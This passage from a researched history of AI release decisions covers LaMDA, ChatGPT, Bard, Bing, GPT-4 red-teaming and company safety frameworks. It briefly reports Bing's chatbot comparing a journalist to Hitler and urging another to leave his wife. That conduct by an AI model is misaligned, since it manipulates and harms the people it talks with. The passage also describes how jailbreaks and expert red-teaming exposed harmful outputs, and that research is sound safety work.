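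Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most other large language models. The team used more data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA. According to *LaMDA* (2022), the largest version had 137 billion parameters, and the system produced several possible replies, filtered them for safety, checked them against an outside source of facts and chose the best.

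De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, to build it into the Google Assistant and later to offer a public demo. The Assistant team, whose product had more than 500 million monthly users, experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve the demo. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, chief executive Sundar Pichai instead played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. The accompanying announcement, *LaMDA*, named hateful language, bias and misleading information among the risks and called minimising them the company's "highest priority".

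Pichai personally asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise to release their chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded a startup, Character. In 2022, it let the public chat with bots that imitated figures such as Socrates.

Two disputes made language models a more sensitive subject for Google. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher at the company, left after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, which Google denied. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that LaMDA was sentient and published conversations with it, and Google fired him. Lemoine said Google had considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. That August, Google began letting small groups of people in the United States try LaMDA through an app,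 AI Test Kitchen, which limited them to a few set exercises.

### Why Google held LaMDA back

Pichai defended the decision in April 2026 on the podcast Cheeky Pint. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he said LaMDA still gave answers that could be dangerous or inconsistent. He said the model had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. He also said Google held search-related products to a high standard of quality.

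Google's publications from the time support part of this account. In January 2022, Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) described its work on measuring safety as "very early". Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Jeff Dean, who led Google's research, also said the company's early chatbot had safety problems and was not always accurate enough by search standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026).

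Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, put more weight on Google's concern for its reputation. He told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that public relations was "always top of mind for leaders" and that the memory of Tay hung over the project. Nemade was also the source for the report that Google's leaders had cited their AI principles when they refused to release Meena. Both explanations may be right, since executives can believe a safety argument and also worry about headlines. But Nemade stopped working on the chatbot in 2020, so he had no direct part in the later decisions about LaMDA.

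Shazeer said he left because he and De Freitas would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". The remark fits the view that large companies had more to lose. Google's spokesman likewise said the company had to be more thoughtful than smaller startups about releasing AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in almost $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* pointed out that a chatbot that answered questions directly might give people less reason to click on advertisements.

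In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a former DeepMind employee who had moved to OpenAI, claimed that DeepMind, then a separate laboratory within Alphabet, had built a product similar to ChatGPT a year before it (IT之家, *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？*, 2026). He said that the company held back the product, LMChat, for fear that it would compete with Google Search, and that DeepMind was not allowed to release products that might disrupt Google's existing business. According to Jay (2026), in *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！*, Sottiaux had worked on the team. He was speaking as an employee of Google's main rival, just as Pichai was defending his own record.

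Safety concerns explain well why Google did not release a public demo of LaMDA, but they explain less well why it refused access to outside researchers. Those researchers could have helped find the faults that worried the company, and OpenAI had already shown with GPT-2 that a developer could share a model under contract. Concern about reputation and search revenue explains both refusals. Google's decision to offer testers an imperfect chatbot after ChatGPT became popular also suggests that its standard for release depended partly on what competitors did. Still, LaMDA was unreliable, and because Google's main product answers questions, it had good reason to fear that confident mistakes would harm both its users and the company.

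### Imagen and the first Claude

Google gave more detailed reasons for withholding its image generators. When it announced Imagen in May 2022, it said it would not release the code or a public demo without further safeguards. It had trained the model partly on unfiltered material from the web, which contained pornography, racist language and harmful stereotypes, and it had found social biases in the model's output. It also feared misuse. In June, Google withheld its next image generator, Parti, for similar reasons.

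OpenAI had also found biases in DALL-E 2. Requests for lawyers and flight attendants, for example, produced stereotyped pictures. When OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data to protect women, the model drew fewer women in general. The two companies saw much the same problem in the same spring, and OpenAI responded by starting with 400 users while Google admitted none. Solaiman notes that the developer of a closed system can choose which results to show, such as only animals or human silhouettes. Outsiders therefore could not check how serious Imagen's faults were.

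Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company said it was careful about demonstrating advanced abilities because it did not want to speed up the development of more capable AI. By then it had begun to offer Claude, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

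Anthropic feared that other developers might work faster once they saw what was possible, whereas OpenAI had worried about spammers and Google about biased or false answers. Anthropic's reason no longer applies once a competitor releases something comparable, and Anthropic gave it only after that had happened. But unlike Google, Anthropic had no search business to protect, and it gave up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. Its decision is therefore stronger evidence than Google's of a company choosing caution against its own commercial interest.

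### The developers who published weights

Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, helped found EleutherAI in July 2020. It began as an online chat server for volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Stella Biderman, one of its leaders, later told the US Senate that the founders thought OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had held back innovation and research into the model's limitations and biases. EleutherAI published GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022.

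EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* responds to safety concerns that people had raised "many times". Its first argument is that some safety research requires the weights, because researchers cannot learn how a model works internally by sending it questions through an API. With the weights, they could study GPT-3-sized models while these were still fairly harmless, and so prepare for more dangerous ones. However, EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

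The second argument was that withholding models was futile. EleutherAI estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper describing it, because the paper showed that building a larger model worked. The group reasoned that if volunteers using donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. Its own record only partly supports this. Its largest model in 2022 came almost two years after GPT-3 and had about a ninth as many parameters. But companies and institutes in the United States, China and South Korea had also built large models, so well-funded groups clearly did not need OpenAI's weights.

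EleutherAI also thought that restricting language models distracted people from cheaper sources of disinformation, such as troll farms, and that selling access through an API had "many of the hallmarks of security theatre". OpenAI's figures are evidence against the charge of security theatre, since they show that it stopped hundreds of abusers. But from 2021, anyone OpenAI cut off could download GPT-J, a weaker model, and try again.

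Meta took a middle course in May 2022 with OPT-175B, a model about as large as GPT-3. It published documentation of the training data and let anyone download the smaller versions, but gave the largest only to researchers who applied, under a licence that banned commercial use. Solaiman warns that such limits are unreliable for downloadable models, because researchers share the files with one another and the developer cannot see it.

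The BigScience project published BLOOM two months later. More than 1,000 researchers had built it in over 30 working groups, whose subjects ranged from the choice of data to the carbon footprint. Its Responsible AI License lets people download and modify the model but forbids certain uses. Like the API companies, BigScience believed a developer should prohibit misuse, but it relied on the law to enforce the ban. That was a weak form of control, since a licensor has to discover a violation, identify the user and pay for a lawsuit.

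Stability AI used a similar licence for Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It had planned a staged release but lost control of the timing when the weights leaked after 12 days, and it published them officially that month. Stable Diffusion could run on an ordinary gaming computer, so far more people could use it at home than could use BLOOM or OPT-175B. Users could switch off its safety filter, which mainly blocked sexual images and let violent ones through. OpenAI was still admitting people to DALL-E 2 in batches at the time.

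Meta's science model Galactica followed in November. Solaiman cites its three-day public demo as a case of many users quickly exposing a model's flaws. Meta removed the demo, which anyone could use in a browser, but researchers could still download the weights, and Meta could not recall downloaded copies.

### How far the caution reached

Solaiman compared prominent releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers closed or limited their language models more often after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly open, and the more powerful ones, especially from large companies, were mostly closed. Google and DeepMind were the most likely to release nothing, while OpenAI most often chose restricted access. Solaiman suggests that powerful models may have needed more careful safeguards, and that more large companies could by then build such models and keep them closed.

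Expectations had shifted since 2019, when OpenAI had to defend withholding a model, and EleutherAI now published a defence of releasing one. But OpenAI also felt obliged to explain why it offered GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing it openly, so neither choice had become the unquestioned default. Language researchers were also divided. In a survey that Solaiman cites, only about half thought developers should bear responsibility for how others misuse their systems.

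Caution was strongest among a few large or well-funded developers, and for most of them it also suited their business interests. EleutherAI, BigScience and Stability AI, which saw open access as part of their purpose, never adopted it, and Meta did so only in part. De Freitas and Shazeer offered chatbots to the public after they left Google. None of the companies that held back had promised the others that it would continue. Nemade told Kantrowitz he was convinced that Google would have kept its chatbot unreleased if OpenAI had not forced it to act.

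## ChatGPT and fast release, 2022 to 2023

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI made ChatGPT free to anyone who signed up. Unlike GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, it had no waiting list. Within four months Microsoft and Google had released chatbots too, over objections from some of their own staff.

### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT

On 1 October 2022, Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came to light in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Altman expected the release to discourage others from publishing similar models and to make it harder for new projects to raise money. OpenAI published no such model at the time, and the quoted passage does not mention a chatbot, so it cannot explain the launch of ChatGPT that November.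 But it suggests that Altman already saw early release as a way to hold off competitors.

OpenAI (2022) gave a different reason in its launch announcement. It called ChatGPT a "research preview" and said it wanted to learn about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses from users, who could win up to $500 in API credits for their feedback. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible and sometimes obeyed harmful instructions, and that its content filter would miss some unsafe material.

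Four of the people behind ChatGPT told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that they did not consider it much of an advance. It was a version of GPT-3.5 with a chat window and extra training on conversations. Developers had been using the same basic models through the API for almost a year. OpenAI's staff and some outside groups got the chatbot to misbehave, but only in ways that GPT-3.5 also did. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk". John Schulman, a co-founder, worried most about invented facts. OpenAI's "limited evaluations" suggested that ChatGPT was slightly more truthful and safer than other available models, and the team thought that was good enough.

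OpenAI had reasoned the same way about the last version of GPT-2, judging the model by how much it added to what people could already get. This comparison accounts for a model's abilities but not for how many people will use them. Before ChatGPT, most people had used GPT-3.5 only through other companies' products, if at all. Schulman said that ChatGPT scored about the same as earlier models on standard tests and differed mainly in being easier to use.

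According to The Verge (2024), Schulman made the final decision with two weeks left in November, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to finish the work. In a staff betting pool on the number of first-week users, the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Many employees who had not worked on it, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. By January it had about 100 million users, according to estimates reported in *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (Heaven, 2023).

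ChatGPT's release was not especially fast when measured from the end of model training. The underlying model had finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI had tested early versions of the chatbot for a few months. OpenAI released it to the public while continuing to study a stronger model, GPT-4, which outside experts had been testing since August. The hurried parts were the last two weeks and the jump from a small group of early testers to the whole public. The Verge reported that roughly 10% of those testers had used the chatbot every day, which the team later saw as a sign that it might last.

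### Google's code red

In mid-December, Google employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI work, replied that wrong answers posed much more "reputational risk" to Google than to a startup, so Google had to move "more conservatively", according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (2022) explains that people who saw a Google chatbot spread misinformation might stop trusting Google's search results. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* (2022) reported that Google would keep LaMDA mostly behind the scenes until it was more reliable. At a San Francisco conference that month, James Manyika, a senior vice president, also warned of "an extraordinary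 range of risks and challenges", according to Curry's *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (2022).

Two years earlier, the engineers who wanted to release Meena had needed to persuade Google's leaders, but now the leaders had to justify the delay to their own staff.

Google was also preparing to release AI products. Its Advanced Technology Review Council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch to go over products for the company's May conference, according to a slide presentation obtained by The New York Times, whose article appeared in Deccan Herald. That was about when Dean was telling employees to be patient. In December, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that management had declared a "code red". A memo and an audio recording they had obtained showed that chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups. Google reassigned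 people from research, Trust and Safety, and other teams to help develop and release AI products.

By January 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features. In its slides, Google made accuracy and safety priorities for the search demonstration. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output without promising to prevent it. Some difference makes sense, since people rely on a search engine for facts in a way they don't rely on a wallpaper maker. But the slides also described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept.

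Altman responded on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He called the change disappointing and said OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. Less than four months earlier, he had proposed an early release to discourage competitors.

Other reports of the code red have weaker sourcing. The Decoder repeated a Bloomberg story, based on unnamed sources, that Google wanted to add generative AI within months to every service with more than a billion users.

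### Bard and Bing

Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. According to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, this was one day before Microsoft planned to show its own chatbot. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that "trusted testers" would get Bard first and the public "in the coming weeks". This was nominally a staged release, but Google announced the public stage before the testers had begun.

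Bard made a factual mistake in its demonstration, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion. Google's executives had been right about the reputational risk, but they still opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Hanna, a critic quoted in *Chatbots Got Big—and Their Ethical Red Flags Got Bigger* (2023), had guessed that the fall in the share price was "not really going to be a cautionary tale".

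Microsoft launched its chatbot inside the Bing search engine on 7 February. Its demonstration contained errors too, according to a CNBC report linked by The Guardian, but its behaviour in conversation was a larger problem. The chatbot likened an Associated Press journalist to Hitler and urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife, as a review of Bard in Fortune (2023) noted. Later that month Microsoft put new limits on the chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google’s Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

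Microsoft took Tay offline in 2016 but kept Bing's chatbot running. Tay was a novelty on Twitter, so Microsoft lost little by removing it, while Bing's chatbot was the company's best chance in years to take users from Google. By 2023 Microsoft could also try to repair bad behaviour while the service stayed online.

Google called Bard an "experiment", as OpenAI had called ChatGPT a "research preview". Google employees told Bloomberg that their leaders expected the public to forgive an experiment's faults. Agarwal similarly said that ChatGPT's risks "felt fine" for a research preview. These labels were warnings to expect mistakes, but they did not limit the number of users.

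After AI-written answers had become part of Google Search, its head, Liz Reid, told staff at another company-wide meeting that Google would not hold back such features because of "occasional problems", according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. In December 2025, as Google's models gained ground, Altman declared a "Code Red" of his own and promised a new model the next week, Fortune (2025) reported.

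### The objections inside Microsoft and Google

Two news investigations in April 2023 described what employees had said before the launches. The New York Times article, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, drew on 15 current and former employees and on internal documents. The Bloomberg article, reprinted by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on 18 current and former Google workers and on documents. The evidence varies by claim.

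| Reported event | Evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in March that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later | Email seen by the reporters | Microsoft's commitment to responsible AI "remains steadfast" |
| Google's top lawyer told the review council that releasing AI was "the company priority" | Recording of Jen Gennai, who ran the team that reviewed AI risks, describing the meeting to her staff | Responsible AI remains a top priority |
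| A Google employee testing Bard called it "a pathological liar" | Screenshots of an internal discussion | Google released Bard as a limited experiment, with safeguards |
| Gennai removed her reviewers' advice to block Bard and played down its risks | Two unnamed people | She corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks |
| Google told ethics staff not to get in the way of new AI products | Unnamed current and former workers | Google continues to invest in these teams |
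| Microsoft did not enforce its AI guidelines consistently | Five unnamed current and former employees | Experts from across Microsoft worked on Bing |

The documents provide the strongest evidence on the pressure from executives. The most serious accusation, that Gennai altered the Bard review, comes from unnamed people, but her reply confirms part of it. She told The New York Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, so even by her account, the people who studied Bard's dangers could describe them but not recommend stopping it. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch.

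Bloomberg also reported that at a December meeting, Gennai discussed the scores Google used to decide whether a product was ready. Products still had to reach 100% on child safety, but she suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Bloomberg does not say whether this came from a document or from people at the meeting. If the account is accurate, Google deliberately considered a lower standard and discussed it with the people responsible for upholding its AI principles.

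People who talk to reporters about their employer are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy with it. Some at Google thought Bard had been through enough checks and was safer than its competitors. Google's earlier caution had also frustrated some employees. One former employee said the company's engineers struggled to get access to its best models and tried out ideas on other companies' models instead. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager for Google's chatbot, saw "some positive changes" in the code red.

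Microsoft began moving faster on AI before ChatGPT's release, though ChatGPT's success may have sped it up further. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided in the summer of 2022 that OpenAI's newest model was ready and pushed every product team to adopt AI. By then, employees had warned in writing that the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups in October 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

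### Longer testing for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, after about six months of testing and safety work and a week before Google opened Bard to the public. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the model's system card, describes how OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. The experts tried to break early versions of the model and then versions with some safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to decide what to fix, then tested again.

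The system card shows GPT-4's answers from before and after this work. When a tester asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, an early version offered suggestions and the launch version refused. In another example, the launch version still produced an antisemitic sentence. Testers also found that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. OpenAI acknowledged that many risks remained, that the experts came mostly from English-speaking Western countries, and that their work was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

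GPT-4 is the best evidence that the turn to speed was not universal. OpenAI had the most popular chatbot in the world and a much better model almost ready, and it still kept to a six-month testing period. But two facts weaken the example. OpenAI tested the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, so it spent most of the six months testing earlier versions. Microsoft also confirmed on release day that Bing's chatbot already ran on GPT-4. Some of the public had therefore been using a customised version for five weeks before anyone outside the companies could read the system card.

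OpenAI kept publishing system cards. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists later ones for DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 with only a short list of limitations, so in this respect its practice became more careful afterward.

### LLaMA and Llama 2

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, only to researchers who applied for access, much as it had done with the largest version of OPT the year before. Within about a week, someone had leaked the weights, and anyone could download them. Irene Solaiman had identified this weakness in restricted releases.

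In July Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2, dropped the application process, and allowed most companies to use the weights commercially. The leak may have convinced Meta that it could not control weights it had shared, or Meta may have liked how quickly outside developers built on LLaMA. Google and Microsoft had also sped up their releases, but they ran their chatbots on their own servers and could still change them, whereas Meta could not change the copies of Llama 2 that others had downloaded.

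### OpenAI's case for releasing early

In February 2023, as Bard and Bing appeared, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained why the company favored iterative deployment. It argued that a developer cannot work out all the right safeguards in advance, because nobody knows how AI will develop and most expert predictions had so far been wrong. A developer that releases nothing until it has built a very powerful system may have only "one shot to get it right", whereas releasing weaker systems first lets it find and correct its mistakes while they do less harm.

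OpenAI extended the argument from developers to everyone else. It said people and governments would have time to see what AI could do, adapt the economy and pass laws "while the stakes are relatively low". It also expected that more use of AI would do good in general. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that the argument appeals because it is easier to prepare for superintelligence, technically or politically, with "concrete AIs to think about".

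OpenAI qualified the policy by saying it would become more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI, and would "significantly change" its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits. Its examples of harms were helping malicious people, disrupting society and the economy, and "accelerating an unsafe race". It did not say how large any of these harms would have to be, or who would decide. It did think developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and it wanted public standards for when to withdraw a model.

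One of the three harms was arguably already visible. Google had declared its code red two months earlier, and its slides linked faster launches to a greater appetite for risk. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the race between chatbots was not yet unsafe, and that if companies were going to compete, they had better learn how while models were weak. But companies that shorten their reviews for weak models may not lengthen them again as models get stronger.

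A related problem with the argument about giving society time is that an early release shows investors, as well as the public, what is coming. Heaven described "yet another gold rush around large language models" within three months of ChatGPT's launch. If that money brought forward the next generation of models, the public got an earlier warning but had less time to act on it. Nobody can say how much ChatGPT lengthened or shortened the time society had to prepare, because several companies had similar chatbots and one of them would probably have released something popular before long.

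### What a developer can learn after release

Iterative deployment works well against problems like jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a chatbot's restrictions. ChatGPT's millions of users found more of them than any test team could have. Some posted screenshots on Twitter, and others wrote to OpenAI privately. The company added the examples to its training data. It also set one chatbot to attack another and trained ChatGPT on the attacks that worked. OpenAI had known that jailbreaks were possible, but Jan Leike, who led its research on making AI do what people want, said it was "very difficult to really anticipate" which problems would matter in use.

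Public use also helped reduce invented facts. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on ChatGPT data for this purpose, and in the company's own tests GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world. GPT-4 was also better in other ways, so public feedback does not account for the whole gain.

Both problems were visible to users, and OpenAI could change the model on its servers. The method fails if either condition is missing. A student who believes a wrong answer does not report it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* points out that invented facts can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because people who have seen it get familiar things right stop checking the rest, so complaints may fall while the harm grows. Skilled criminals and governments do not publicize their successful misuse either, which had also limited what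 OpenAI could learn from monitoring GPT-2.

A developer that can correct a model after release still cannot undo some of the harm the model can do before then. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that OpenAI had adjusted ChatGPT to appeal to more people, made it riskier for some of them, and then made it safer. The correction protected only later users. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as with Llama 2, it cannot correct the copies that others have already downloaded.

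A rival's reaction to a release is also irreversible. If OpenAI had switched off ChatGPT in January 2023, Google would still have known that millions of people wanted a chatbot. Iterative deployment works well for fixing many of the everyday faults of a hosted chatbot. It offers much less protection against harms that spread beyond the server or that nobody notices, which are closer to the dangers OpenAI expected from AGI. OpenAI kept the policy, and Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, submitted to a US Senate forum on AI that December, still credited iterative deployment with much of what the company had come to understand.

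### The call for a pause

In late March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter described developers as locked in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or control, according to Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. The pause would not have slowed the spread of existing models, because companies could have agreed to it and kept selling them.

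No leading developer announced a pause in response. Google said it would soon add its AI to its search engine, and Microsoft was releasing new products every week. By mid-April, Musk was raising money for his own AI company, as SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) noted. This made his signature easy to dismiss, though it reveals little about why the other thousand people signed.

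The letter gave each company a reason to slow down only if the others did too, and it offered no way to check whether they had, but it made objections to the pace of AI more prominent. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT around the same time, and President Biden said that technology companies had a responsibility to make their products safe before releasing them. A few weeks earlier, Schillace had told his colleagues at Microsoft to leave fixable problems until later. Fast release had become normal among the companies, but people outside them had not accepted it as the right standard.

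### What the releases told competitors

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. It examines how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. Anyone can claim to care about safety, so the claim alone carries little information. It becomes more believable as a "costly signal", a statement or action that will make the sender lose money, reputation or political support if it does not follow through.

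The paper compared OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude in 2022. According to the paper, OpenAI meant the GPT-4 system card as a sign of its commitment to safety, and researchers valued it, but ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and made a much stronger impression. Competitors took ChatGPT as a message about how fast to release AI, though OpenAI had not intended it as one. They responded by speeding up or going around their safety and ethics reviews, as Google did with its Green Lane.

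The authors thought Anthropic had made its commitment more credible by giving up possible revenue until another company released a similar product. They wrote that it had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". But the delay had a serious flaw as a signal to competitors, because Anthropic explained it publicly only in March 2023, when the race had started and Anthropic was offering Claude to customers. Google may not have known about the decision in December 2022, in which case it could not have been reassured by it.

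Toner sat on OpenAI's board and was a director at CSET. According to press accounts citing people familiar with the matter, Altman confronted her and said the paper had harmed the company. She told the board she had been writing for academics and wished she had phrased parts of it better. In November the board dismissed Altman, and he returned within days. The paper was at most one cause, since he and the board had clashed repeatedly over other matters, and Toner later said he had withheld information from the board for years.

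## Written promises to test first, 2023 to 2024

In the months after they rushed out chatbots, the leading AI companies began promising in writing to test their next models before release. By May 2024, three of them had also described test results that should stop a release, which the joint principles of 2022 had not done. Nearly all of these results would require abilities that no existing model had.

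### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the US government, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team every major release the document covers. Testers would check whether a model could help with weapons or hacking, whether it could copy itself, and whether it was biased. The companies would also publish their safety test results, except for anything too dangerous to disclose.

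These promises covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, so a company did not have to test a model that only matched GPT-4. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which a second group of companies signed that September, set a stricter rule that covered any model better than the company's own best. Neither version set a minimum testing time or a pass mark, and Claims Journal (2023) pointed out that the July text did not specify who would audit the models or hold the companies to account. The companies also promised to guard unreleased weights against theft, but they could still publish weights on purpose, as Meta had done with Llama 2 in the week of the July promises.

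Anthropic (2023) went further in September with its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2 was at level 2, which meant it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe, defined as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own. Anthropic promised to release such a model only if world-class experts had attacked it, probably for dozens of hours on each dangerous subject, and failed to get seriously useful help.

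Under its policy, Anthropic would stop training stronger models or delay their release if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The company called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy did not change the products Anthropic was already selling.

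In November the UK held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), participants in one discussion concluded that the potential benefits were no reason "to skip or rush safety testing". Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. Leading developers had agreed to such tests, according to *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* (2023), a Reuters report in the Oman Observer.

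The official wording was much weaker. The chair's statement from the summit, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), records that political leaders and ten companies "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together. The government's press release added that governments had a role in seeing that outside testing took place. No company promised to hand over a particular model, or to wait for the test results if it did. People who later accused companies of breaking the Bletchley promise were mostly relying on Sunak's description of it.

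OpenAI published its own rules on 18 December, a month after Altman's dismissal and return. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (OpenAI, 2023) rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would test each model with and without its safeguards, and would release it only if the risk with safeguards was medium or lower. It could continue developing a model rated high, but not one rated critical. OpenAI (2025) still described the same rule in February 2025.

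The chief executive or someone he chose would make these decisions. A Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations but could not block anything. The board could reverse a decision, but three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman had just lost their seats, so a new director had reason to hesitate before overruling him.

Google DeepMind, which Google had formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its own AI researchers, followed on 17 May 2024 with its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company added protections. A model would reach one of these levels if it could significantly help an amateur develop a known biological threat. The company planned "early warning" tests that a model would trigger before it reached such a level. Google DeepMind (2024) described the risks as "beyond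 the reach of present-day models" and aimed to have the framework working by early 2025.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often to test | After each fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | After each twofold increase or a major breakthrough in methods | After each sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning (an aim) |
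| Condition for releasing a dangerous model | Experts cannot get catastrophic help from it | Risk is medium or lower with safeguards | "Appropriate" protections are in place |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Do not release | Put work or release on hold, or take other steps such as more precise tests |

Effective compute is a measure that counts better training methods as well as extra computing power.

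A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum titled a post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. In the framework, Google DeepMind listed several levels of protection but had not yet decided which of them each dangerous capability would require, so an outsider could not have told when the company was breaking its own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had been more specific, although OpenAI called its risk levels speculative.

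Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies accepted the general idea. They included Samsung, xAI, China's Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each would decide what level of risk was intolerable and explain how it would stay below it. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

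This was the strongest promise of the period, and it extended well beyond the few American and British laboratories that had started the practice. But each company chose its own thresholds, and could consult outside testers "as appropriate" and keep commercially sensitive details from the public. Companies could also change their approach if they explained why.

### How an if-then commitment works

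The most complete early example is the treatment of weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, from October of that year.

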